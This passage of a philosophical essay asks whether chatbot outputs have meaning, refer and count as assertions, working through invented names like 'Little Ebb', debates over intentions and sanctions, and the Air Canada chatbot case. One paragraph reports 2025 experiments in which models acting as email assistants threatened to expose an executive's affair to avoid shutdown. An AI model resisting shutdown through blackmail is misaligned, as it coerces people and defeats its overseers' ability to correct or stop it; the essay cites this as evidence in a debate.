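A better test would give a group something to be wrong about. Suppose thirty models agree that a program sorts lists correctly, but when one of them runs it, the list comes out unsorted. The group could just change its shared answer, as the naming groups did. Or its members could treat their earlier agreement as a mistake, withdraw whatever they had built on it, and refuse to let a majority vote overrule the test. Teams of models that write software already repair programs after a failed test, so they can do at least part of this. Such a team would be in much the same position as the woman with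 the litmus paper. The large difference is that people usually decide what the program is for, and so what counts as failure.

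## A name invented by a language model: does it borrow its meaning from people?

In the naming experiment the names stood for nothing, so the agents only had to agree on one. But language models also invent names for things. Suppose Ann gives a chatbot ten years of readings from the harbour's tide gauge. It reports that on most Thursdays the water drops a few centimetres for about twenty minutes, which nobody had noticed, and it calls this drop "Little Ebb". It keeps using the name, and says that Little Ebb is larger in winter and probably comes from a current. Ann tells Ben about Little Ebb, and soon he uses the name too.

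Nobody had used this name for the drop before the chatbot did, so it isn't obvious where its meaning came from. Three claims are also easy to confuse: that the chatbot's words mean something, that the chatbot means something by them, and that it believes what they say. With people, the first can be true without the other two. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give the example of a speaker who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. Her words mean something false about rats, but she didn't mean that and doesn't believe it. A liar means what he says but doesn't believe it. The scorekeeping argument concludes that some artificial systems mean and believe things, so it has to show more than that their words are meaningful.

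### Photocopies and simple text generators

Many people think of a language model as like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written and has no thoughts of its own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. On this view, a model's words can still have meaning, because copies have meanings. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word on her page refers to the poet. So does the word in every printed copy of her book, and even in a photocopy made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty copier.

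Lederman and Mahowald call the meaning of the biographer's own words basic and the meaning of the copies derivative. By their definition, only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce basic meaning. A photocopy has its meaning because of where its marks came from, so that meaning doesn't depend on anyone interpreting it, unlike the intentionality attributed to a chess computer.

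But a copy needs an original, and models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this problem through some very simple text generators. An n-gram model chooses each word by looking at the n − 1 words before it:

P(word_i | word_(i−n+1), …, word_(i−1)).

If n is 1,000, the model has to match the previous 999 words. Usually only one passage in its data matches, so it copies that passage as a photocopier would. If n is 1, it ignores the previous words and draws each word from its data at random. Each word is still a copy with a meaning, but nothing connects the words to each other. By chance the model might even print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", but Lederman and Mahowald judge that this would no more be a meaningful sentence than sand dunes that happened to form the same shape.

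Their next generator takes a human-written sentence and replaces each name in it with a random name from its data. From the sentence about Shakespeare it might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and perhaps nobody had ever thought of it, but it has meaning because the generator keeps the structure of the original. So a new sentence can have derivative meaning if the process that produces it passes on the right features of the data. Lederman and Mahowald settle on intelligibility as the right feature. Grammar alone isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish.

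*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise argues that any connection between a model's words and things must be derivative. It adds that the question of reference arises differently for a model than for a book, because what the model has absorbed from human language may guide what it writes next.

### Marion Starlight

This explanation doesn't cover a name that has never stood for the thing before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts so that they could guess who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. In their second example, a model makes a new picture out of typed characters,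 names its parts and then describes them, so both the parts and their names are new. They assumed, without testing it, that models could do this reliably. Current models do much the same whenever they write a program, naming its parts and then using those names.

If the meaning of such a name is derivative, it has to come from somebody's intentions. The people who rate a model's answers during training might supply it, but Lederman and Mahowald expect models without that training could name things too. The designers might supply it, just as a thermometer's designer intends whatever number it shows to be a temperature. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first team's model could name anything. The user might intend the new name to stand for whoever fits the description, but a program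 could generate the same request at random. Lederman and Mahowald find the last option, the readers, the most promising, but a reader could just as easily understand words that the wind had formed in sand.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends the appeal to designers with the example of a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. When their bank sends an automatic message to "Samuel", the name refers to one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either. That seems right, but the bank's software has a record that connects the name with a customer, whereas nobody designed a connection between "Little Ebb" and a drop in the harbour.

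Lederman and Mahowald suggest instead that GPT-4 may have intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. They rely on a view like Dennett's, on which a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if these explain its behaviour well. They conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should become more confident that models have such states.

But the example is less clear than they suggest, because GPT-4 also credited Marion Starlight with a famous pamphlet in favour of the third estate. That sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès, who outlived Robespierre by more than forty years. GPT-4 may have been referring to Robespierre and made a mistake, or it may have been referring to nobody in particular and combined details that often appear together in books about the Revolution. Further questions could help to decide between these possibilities, as they could with a person.

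### No intentions, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions. On their view, a name invented by a language model has no literal meaning.

To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it's the animal, but everybody else can see that it's a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, what "bat" meant depended on what she intended, even though her listeners would naturally take it the other way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any set of sounds could belong to infinitely many possible languages,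 and something has to tie the speaker to one of them. Sita doesn't have to think about any of this, as long as her concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

They point out that software turns text into numbered tokens before a model's network processes it, and that "bat" gets the same encoding whether it stands for an animal or for equipment. The network could have learned from protein sequences instead, and they see no way for it to tell that its numbers stand for words.

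The point about "bat" is weak. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, the network then computes a new representation of each word from the words around it, so it can represent the two kinds of bat differently. And if an implicit intention is only a link between an inner representation and what somebody says, researchers can look for such links in a model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that nothing inside a model represents animals, and that claim is harder to settle.

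One could resist their argument by saying that a model borrows its meanings from other speakers. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something about him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use a case like this to argue that models could refer to things by belonging to a community that uses the names.

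Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name also requires an intention, even if only an implicit one. They quote the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. In any case, borrowing can't explain "Little Ebb", since there was nobody to borrow it from.

Another way to resist is to say that a word's meaning is its role in reasoning. On this view, to mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A and B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical circuit can fit the same pattern. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are already claims that could be true. This is a good objection to a theory based only on patterns inside a machine. It has less force against Brandom, for whom using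 "and" also affects what a speaker has to answer for, since nobody asks a circuit to answer for anything. But then a defender of the chatbot has to show that it, unlike a circuit, answers for something.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also doubt that models pass on derivative meaning. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If its writing had the same statistics as English writing, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. But a photocopier would also make the same copies in both communities, and they accept that photocopies have meanings. They have a better reason for doubt, which is that a photocopier keeps an author's words in order, whereas a model rearranges them.

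Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the appearance of meaning by saying that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the words. They call the result ersatz meaning and think it often helps people learn things. But if meaning always requires the right intention, some human speech is hard to account for too. The speaker who said "rats" did not intend to use that word. Her concept of cats explains why she spoke, so on their account "rats" should perhaps have meant cats, or nothing. It is much more natural to say that she said something false about rats.

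### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić conclude that a speaker's intentions don't determine which words she uses or what those words mean. English has two words "racket", for example. One comes through French from an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the other began as an imitation of a noise. On their account, a speaker uses whichever word her mind selected from its stock, even if she intended something else. Language models also learn words from people and select them, so their words have ordinary meanings too. The paper compares them to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess although it doesn't intentionally follow the rules. It says explicitly that this doesn't show that a chatbot means or believes anything.

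Stone and Stojnić deal with "Marion Starlight" by imagining that a friend plays the guessing game. The friend is thinking of Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but muddles the facts and gives a description that fits Robespierre. They think the description is about Robespierre. That's doubtful, because if someone guessed Robespierre and the friend said, "No, Barras," the guesser would complain that the clues were false, and they could only be false if they were about Barras.

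"Little Ebb" suits their view better. They hold that what a new name refers to depends on the circumstances in which somebody introduces it and on the surrounding conversation. The chatbot introduced this name while describing readings that contain the drop.

Grindrod also thinks that a model's words can have meaning even if the model has no meaningful mental states. He adapts a distinction that the British philosopher Gareth Evans drew between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to what people know about it, while consumers only pick up the information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are only ever consumers.

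But the chatbot introduced "Little Ebb" and supplied everything people knew about it at first, much as a producer would. Grindrod could reply that the chatbot had only a file of readings, whereas Ann can go to the harbour and look. Still, astronomers name stars they know only from instrument data.

Grindrod also considers the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory that words get their meanings from a history in which people kept repeating them because they were useful to speakers and hearers. A new name has no such history yet. On this theory, "Little Ebb" would probably get much of its meaning later, as Ann and Ben found it useful and repeated it.

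### Following the name along a chain

In Brandom's account, names depend on anaphora, as the word "it" does. If the chatbot writes, "There is a small drop on Thursdays. It lasts twenty minutes," a scorekeeper has to look back to the first sentence to know what the second commits anyone to. Brandom thinks each use of a name depends on earlier uses in the same way. Huang defends a similar account of names against two older views, that a name is a disguised description and that a name has a bearer but no sense. On Brandom's account, Lucy can talk about Peano without knowing any true description of him.

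Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes how a name spreads. The people involved in introducing it form a "baptismal core", and everyone else gets the name through a series of transfers, each of which in principle preserves what the name refers to. Ann belongs to the core for "Little Ebb". Her use of the name goes back to the chatbot's words "a small drop", and Ben's use goes back to hers.

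Ben now notices that the harbour's dredger works on Thursdays and that the drop comes when it passes the gauge. He tells Ann that Little Ebb isn't a current. Because his use of the name takes its content from hers, she counts this as incompatible with what she and the chatbot have said, so one of the claims must be withdrawn. If "Little Ebb" had just meant whatever each of them believed about it, Ben would only have changed the subject. When he later paints "Little Ebb" on his boat, he starts a new chain, and "Little Ebb needs a new engine" is compatible with everything Ann has said about the tide.

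Some critics think this account takes too much for granted. A scorekeeper has to know that "it" goes back to the drop and not to the gauge, and it's hard to see how she could know this without already knowing what the speaker was referring to. Brandom also makes the content of a claim depend on the speaker's other commitments, and *Keeping track of individuals* argues that this leads to irresolvable difficulties about how two people can share a content. The chain gives Ann and Ben a common topic, but they may still not mean quite the same thing when they talk about it.

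The more serious difficulty for the chatbot is that a chain of uses can pass on a reference but can't supply one that the first use lacked. Suppose the chatbot misread the data and there is no drop. Until somebody checks, Ann and Ben can draw conclusions about Little Ebb and disagree about its cause just as carefully as if the drop were real. Astronomers did this with Vulcan, a planet that Urbain Le Verrier proposed in 1859 to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They searched for it and argued about it for decades, but it doesn't exist.

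Brandom would say that this question also belongs to the practice. When Ann says that the chatbot's name refers to something, she uses a phrase like "the thing the chatbot called Little Ebb", which refers back to the chatbot's words. Once she has checked the readings, she is entitled to say that there is such a thing, and that seems enough to show that the words refer. But Ann is now the one claiming that the drop exists, and she is responsible for that claim.

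She could have done all this with a much simpler machine, such as a plotting program that marks unusual dips and labels each one with two random words from a list. If it had printed "Little Ebb" beside the Thursday drop, Ann and Ben could have followed the same chain from that label, but nobody would think the program had referred to anything. So the chain shows that readers can keep track of a reference, but not that the machine at the start of it refers to anything.

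The name doesn't get all its meaning from people either. They supplied the words "little" and "ebb" and the practice of naming things, but a gauge connects the name to the drop, and it recorded the drop long before anyone had thought about it.

Unlike the plotting program, the chatbot goes on using the name. If Ann applies it to a two-hour drop last Tuesday, the chatbot can object that this was something else. When she tells it about the dredger, it can withdraw what it said about a current and keep the name. This is better evidence that the chatbot refers to the drop, because it helps keep later uses of the name tied to that drop. But Ann still has to decide whether its objection is a claim that the chatbot answers for, or only a string of words that she can use to correct herself.

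## "The capital of France is Paris": is a chatbot's answer an assertion?

If a chatbot writes that Paris is the capital of Belgium, the name still refers to Paris, but the sentence is false. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that debates about reference leave this problem largely unresolved, because models may refer successfully and still produce claims that are false or unstable. The paper draws on Brandom to shift the focus from reference to assertion, commitment and accountability.

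An assertion is a speech act that puts a claim forward as true and makes the speaker answerable for it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what the capital of France is, and it answers, "The capital of France is Paris." A teacher who gave that answer would be making an assertion. If the chatbot is making one too, its answer is about the simplest support there could be for step 3 of the scorekeeping argument, the claim that scorekeepers properly treat some artificial systems as committed to things. If it isn't, more complicated answers are unlikely to be assertions either.

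### What it takes to assert something

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides accounts of assertion into normative and descriptive ones. On normative accounts, norms are essential to the practice of asserting. Brandom's account is normative, since a speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Other normative accounts give a rule, such as that people should assert only what they know. (Rival versions of the rule replace knowledge with truth, belief or justified belief.)

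A descriptive account explains assertion without relying on norms, often in terms of the speaker's intentions. The British philosopher Paul Grice described the relevant intentions in 1957. The speaker intends the hearer to form a belief, to recognize this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.

The chatbot's answer looks like an assertion if we judge by the behaviour that goes with commitment. If the user says she thought it was Lyon, the chatbot will stand by Paris and explain why. Leighton, who uses the same example, points out that the answer implies that Paris is in France and rules out Lyon as the capital. The answer also fits the rule to assert only what is true. It is harder to say whether it fits the rule to assert only what one knows, because knowing something normally involves believing it, and nobody has yet shown that chatbots believe anything. It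 is also doubtful that the chatbot intended the user to recognize any intention of its own.

The truth of a chatbot's answer is weak evidence that it is an assertion, since a clock can also give the correct time. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give better reasons for taking the idea of chatbot assertion seriously. People use chatbots because their answers are informative, which helps explain why chatbots exist. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words at different times. If a chatbot invents a king of France in answer to a history question, people complain that it is "hallucinating", but they don't complain if it invents one in a bedtime story. Finally, chatbots can flexibly defend and retract what they say, whereas clocks and recorded announcements can't do either.

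Fisher (2024) describes what chatbots do as "issuing propositional contents in response to fact-seeking prompts". This wording fits the Paris answer without implying that the chatbot is a speaker. The disagreement is about what an assertion requires beyond this.

### Does a speaker need a theory of mind?

If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they wouldn't have asserted it. One natural explanation is that they didn't intend to say anything, and many philosophers think the same is true of chatbots. In *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), Mitchell Green and Jan Michel proposed that a speaker needs only an objective instead of an intention. A machine might have an objective even if intentions require consciousness.

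Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, accepts this change but doubts that it helps. An intention or objective of the right sort is about what the hearer believes, and he argues that language models can't have objectives about beliefs:

1. Language models learn only statistical associations, so they don't understand causes.
2. A theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states and use them to explain behaviour, is a theory about causes. It includes claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
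3. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief.
4. To assert something, a speaker must aim to affect what a hearer believes.
5. So language models can't assert anything.

Line 1 comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, covering 1600 to 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on days when the church there had held prayers for it within the past month than on other days. In symbols,

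P(rain | prayer) > P(rain).

It doesn't follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain),

where "do(prayer)" means that somebody makes the prayer happen whatever the weather has been like. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to come before rain. If so, praying for a wet weekend would make no difference. The statistics alone fit either explanation, and Pearl argues that nobody can get from such statistics to causes without some causal assumptions to start with.

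This is convincing about bare statistics, but the text that models train on also contains people's conclusions about causes, including the conclusion that drought explains the pattern in Murcia. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from text or talk. Developers also train current models by letting them act, for example by having them change a line of a program and run it to see what happens, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Tiehen acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial, and these forms of training make it harder to apply to current models.

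Models also do well on tests of theory of mind. In one test, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered that Alice would look in the original folder. In a 2024 study, GPT-4 got 93% of the most deeply nested questions right (those of the form "I know that you believe that I want…"), while human adults got 82%.

Tiehen replies that a model could get these results without inferring hidden causes. People have to infer each other's pains as the hidden causes of crying, but the word "pain" is as visible on a page as the word "crying", so a model can learn how the two words go together. He adds that a system with a real theory of mind would use it constantly to plead, lie and threaten, and he saw very little of this. He writes that if models regularly did such things to get what they wanted, it would be "far more compelling evidence"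 than any test score.

Some evidence of this kind now exists. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments in which models from several developers, working as email assistants in a made-up company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers designed the situation to leave the models few other options, so we can learn little from it about how often models make threats. But making a threat to get someone to change his plans is what Tiehen said he would expect from a system that understood other minds.

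Even if Tiehen is right about models, his conclusion depends on line 4, a premise he doesn't argue for. He admits that it may fail on other accounts, for example if asserting something only means expressing a belief, which a speaker might do without having the concept of belief. It also seems to fail on Brandom's account, where an assertion creates a commitment whether or not the speaker was aiming at anybody's beliefs. But part of the worry remains, because a full participant in the practice has to keep score on other people, and if beliefs are commitments, as Brandom thinks, that already involves keeping track of what they believe.

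### Breaking a rule and knowing the rule

*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats chatbots as asserters, though bad ones. Its example is a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. To assert something is to present oneself as in a position to know it, and the paper argues that models trained on human feedback systematically do this without access to justification. On this view, the model has broken a norm of assertion.

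But only something that is subject to a rule can break it. A stopped clock shows the wrong time without breaking any rule against false statements. And whether an answer lacks justification depends on the particular system. In 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. In October it described the fall in detail, including Major's good-natured smile. In November, asked the same question, it said there was no record of any such incident. Many current chatbots can look things up before they answer, so the user who asks about France may get an answer backed by a good source.

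Perhaps a speaker is subject to the norms of assertion only if it grasps them. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with a puzzle from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing. Yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it.

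The researchers gave 12 models sentences of this kind on 200 topics, spoken by an imaginary person called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Like people, the models generally rated these sentences as better than outright contradictions but worse than ordinary remarks. The result held when the wording changed. In another test, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds, "but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it, so the remark makes sense. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary remark in the same setting, it rose by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or just reading it.

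The researchers then compared how each model would speak with how it interpreted speakers. When asked what they would say in various situations, the models mostly asserted what the speaker believed. If the evidence pointed to rain but the speaker believed it was dry, they would say only that it wasn't raining. As listeners, however, they treated "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" as something a speaker in that situation might say. Their written reasoning suggested why, since some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases and then applied what they had learned about the paradox. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

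That is a fair conclusion about how the models judged Robin, but it matters less for whether they are subject to the norm. The training text contains a great deal of discussion of this famous puzzle, so it is a poor test of unprompted understanding. When the models chose what to say, they mostly kept to a norm of saying what one believes. Plenty of people do the same without being able to explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. Williams and Bayne suggest that an implicit grasp of the norms may be enough, for people as well as chatbots.

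### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its outputs only have to be likely continuations of a text. Models tuned for correctness, or for keeping to their sources, may meet it. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that even these models fail the second, because assertion is a social practice with norms and taking part in it requires being open to penalties for breaking them.

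Williams and Bayne explain that sanctioning a speaker in this sense involves people keeping track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker being sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. People do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human feedback may make some chatbots sensitive to that. But according to Butlin and Viebahn, losing credibility isn't bad for a chatbot. For something to be bad for it, the chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

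They support this with the example of a thermometer that has a button for people to press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to people's judgements of its credibility, but it would be strange to say that anyone had sanctioned it, or that its readings were assertions. The comparison with chatbots is closer than it may look, because many chatbots have a thumbs-down button, and developers can use the clicks in training.

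Retraining is a sanction in the undemanding sense that was enough for the villagers and their hut, since it makes the same behaviour less likely in future. But recalibrating the thermometer is a sanction in that sense too. Retraining is also more like a product recall than a reprimand, because the company does it, not the user who got the wrong answer, and perhaps months later in response to thousands of complaints.

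Correction in conversation looks more promising. In Leighton's example, a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a user objects that it's Canberra, and the chatbot apologizes and corrects itself. Because the chatbot may make the same mistake in the next conversation, Leighton concludes that it hasn't really revised anything. But requiring a lasting effect seems too strict. A man with severe amnesia will also forget the correction by tomorrow, but he has still made a claim and lost his entitlement to it. In the scorekeeping model, the sanction is complete as soon as the user stops treating the chatbot as entitled to "Sydney" and to whatever it had based on that.

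A user might also stop trusting the chatbot and stop asking it about geography. The company could lose a customer, but the chatbot would answer any question she asked later as readily as before. People also stop using maps that mislead them, but they don't think of this as punishing the map.

A speaker doesn't seem to have to care about a penalty to assert something. A dying man who tells his daughter that he buried the family silver under the apple tree has made an assertion, though he will be dead before anyone can dig there and so has no reason to fear for his credibility. There is still some case for requiring that the sanctioned party care, because a fine is no penalty for someone who has no use for money. Butlin and Viebahn could also answer that the dying man is at least the kind of being who can have something to lose. That's true, but then the risk of a penalty isn't what makes his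 remark an assertion. Speakers don't have to care to be reliable either, since chatbots can be fairly reliable because of how developers train them, whether or not they care.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a different reason why caring matters. Almotahari holds that assertion at its best is a cooperative way of passing on knowledge, in which the speaker takes proper account of what the hearer is trying to find out. Almotahari calls this attitude discursive respect and argues that fairness requires hearers to return it. You owe a stranger an apology if you walk off while she is giving you directions, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser while it is still answering. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for you, and that without the capacity for that respect it can't make assertions. The likely explanation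 is that current models can't suffer the kind of harm that disrespect does to people.

The browser example is persuasive, but perhaps the chatbot does its part in the conversation and we owe it nothing because nothing we do could make it worse off. In that case, the missing obligation is evidence about what we can do to the chatbot, and much weaker evidence about whether it takes account of what we want to know. Almotahari already accepts that respect needn't be mutual when an adult talks with a small child, because the adult is acting as a caretaker, and this may not be the only exception.

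Almotahari also argues that a model without discursive respect doesn't understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Someone who has the concept of winning at chess knows how to use it to choose moves. Likewise, someone who has the concept of truth knows how to use it to choose what to assert, so as to get things right for the hearer. But a vain expert who despises her audience, and is careful only because she hates being wrong, surely knows what truth is.

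For Brandom, a speaker can lose entitlement without caring or even noticing, so a chatbot can be sanctioned in this way even if it is indifferent. But counting lost entitlement as a sanction makes the sanction condition less useful to a defender of step 3. Losing an entitlement can't show that something is subject to a norm in the first place, because only something that already had entitlements can lose one. A beating can show this even if nobody has yet decided whether the creature has any normative statuses. When the user strikes "Sydney" off the chatbot's page in her score, she already assumes that the chatbot should have a page.

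### Toddlers, toy fire engines and unlicensed weddings

Several philosophers have looked for a description of the Paris answer that falls between full assertion and none. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots with toddlers. When a toddler answers "zoo!" to a question about what she did today, it isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She only partly understands what she says, and she isn't sensitive to her reputation in the way an adult is. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, which is to assertion roughly what toddling is to walking. They argue that most objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots partly have the features assertion requires. As for the thermometer, they say it has hardly any of the other features. It can't defend its readings or switch to telling a story, and if it could, we would be less confident in denying that it was at least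 a proto-asserter.

Green and Michel deny that anything can be partly a speech act, because they think promising and asserting don't come in degrees. They have a point about commitment. The abilities needed to make promises may develop gradually, but nobody is half committed to paying back ten pounds. Likewise, the user is either entitled to hold the chatbot to "Paris" or not. Families do go easy on toddlers, but partly because they expect them to grow into full speakers. Toddlers also care a great deal about what happens to them and can explain very little, whereas a chatbot can explain almost anything and may care about nothing. Williams and Bayne accept these differences, but the term "proto-assertion" makes it easy to overlook how large they are.

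Sambrotta rejects the term "proto-assertion" because he thinks that models grasp a different kind of norm rather than part of the right one. His own term, "degenerate speech acts", builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's study of the conditions that speech acts must meet to succeed. If a man without a licence pronounces a couple married, he says the right words but the couple are still unmarried. Sambrotta holds that a chatbot's answer likewise has the form of an assertion but fails as one, because there is no agent to undertake the commitment.

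The comparison with Austin's cases isn't much help in deciding whether Sambrotta is right. At the wedding, anyone can say what is missing and ask to see the licence. Sambrotta thinks the chatbot lacks the ability to undertake commitments, but his opponents dispute this. "Degenerate speech act" is a good name for the Paris answer if he is right, but it gives his opponents no new reason to agree.

Fintan Mallory argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) that people who talk to chatbots are playing a game of make-believe. Children can treat a cardboard box as a fire engine without thinking it could put out a fire, and users can likewise treat a chatbot as a character who makes assertions, although the chatbot itself asserts nothing. This explains why talking to a chatbot feels like a conversation. But Mallory also holds that chatbots and calculators don't differ in their ability to perform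 speech acts, and that chatbots are just better props. Williams and Bayne find this hard to accept, because a chatbot seems closer than a calculator to being a speaker, and not only in appearance.

Make-believe also fits the holiday planner badly. She buys a ticket to Paris because of what the chatbot told her, whereas a child who smells real smoke will leave the cardboard box and fetch an adult. Mallory can make the good reply that people sometimes learn real things through pretence, but this doesn't show that the planner is pretending when she asks the chatbot to justify its answer. She may be mistaken to treat the chatbot as answerable, but she seems to do so in earnest. If she were only pretending, her treatment of it couldn't support step 3.

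### Does the question have a single answer?

The theorists mostly agree about what the chatbot does when it answers the user. They disagree about what an assertion needs.

| Position | What the Paris answer is | Deciding premise |
|---|---|---|
| Tiehen | not an assertion | a speaker must aim at the hearer's beliefs |
| Butlin and Viebahn | not an assertion | losing credibility must be bad for the speaker |
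| Almotahari | not an assertion | a speaker must be capable of respect that hearers ought to return |
| Sambrotta | a degenerate speech act | only an agent that can undertake commitments can assert |
| Mallory | a move in a game of make-believe | chatbots are no more able to perform speech acts than calculators |
| Williams and Bayne | a proto-assertion | the capacity to assert comes in degrees |
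| *The Polite Liar* | an assertion | to assert is to present oneself as in a position to know |
| Leighton | depends on the theory of meaning | no single theory sets the conditions for taking part in language |

Leighton thinks we shouldn't ask whether chatbots really speak as if there were one standard for speaking. Every major theory can accept that chatbots take up what people say, repair misunderstandings and respond to correction. Each theory adds further conditions, such as the intentions Grice requires of speakers or a causal link to the world, and Leighton recommends adding these only when they help to explain something. For example, we can explain how the user learned that Paris is the capital of France without appealing to Grice's intentions, but we probably need them to tell whether a speaker was hinting at something.

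This is sensible advice for many purposes, but it doesn't settle step 3. The scorekeeping argument already relies on Brandom's theory, so a defender has to say whether the Paris answer is a commitment by his standards. Leighton thinks it can function as a commitment in a conversation but isn't fully one, because the chatbot doesn't recognize the claim as its own. Yet on Brandom's account, people have many commitments that they don't recognize. The woman who said that grass is green was committed to its being coloured without having thought about it. Leighton could answer that she at least knew she was making the first claim, and that all her other commitments depend on it. A defender of step 3 would then have to show either that the chatbot also recognizes that it is making a claim, or that a speaker can have commitments without ever recognizing this.

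Miller, in *Holding Large Language Models to Account*, is more optimistic and argues that if models can make real contributions to science, they can genuinely use language and be held responsible for their errors. Models do now make such contributions, most clearly in mathematics, but the step to responsibility needs more support. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The proof depended on the computer, which checked far more cases than they could have checked by hand, but the mathematicians would have had to answer for any mistake it made. A chatbot, unlike that computer, can at least discuss its mistakes. Even so, if it had told the user that the capital of France was Lyon and she had bought a train ticket there, she would hardly have expected the chatbot to compensate her.

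## An airline chatbot's false advice: who is held to what it said

Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt about bereavement fares, and Moffatt asked the airline for the discount. Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the chatbot's advice. Customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied on 17 November, but Air Canada refused. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page explaining that the airline didn't accept such requests after the trip.

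An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still wouldn't pay. It argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, noted that the airline never explained why. Rivers wrote that it was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was, in Rivers's words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this remarkable, since the chatbot was just part of the website, and it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Rivers awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought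 the total to C$812.02.

In scorekeeping terms, Rivers counted the chatbot's statement among Air Canada's commitments. The airline was then committed to two incompatible claims and wanted to answer only for the one that suited it. Rivers asked why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, and Air Canada had no answer. The airline was committed to what the chatbot had told Moffatt whether or not anyone there knew about it, just as Ann was committed to things about Dora's lorry that she had never considered.

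### Speaking for somebody else

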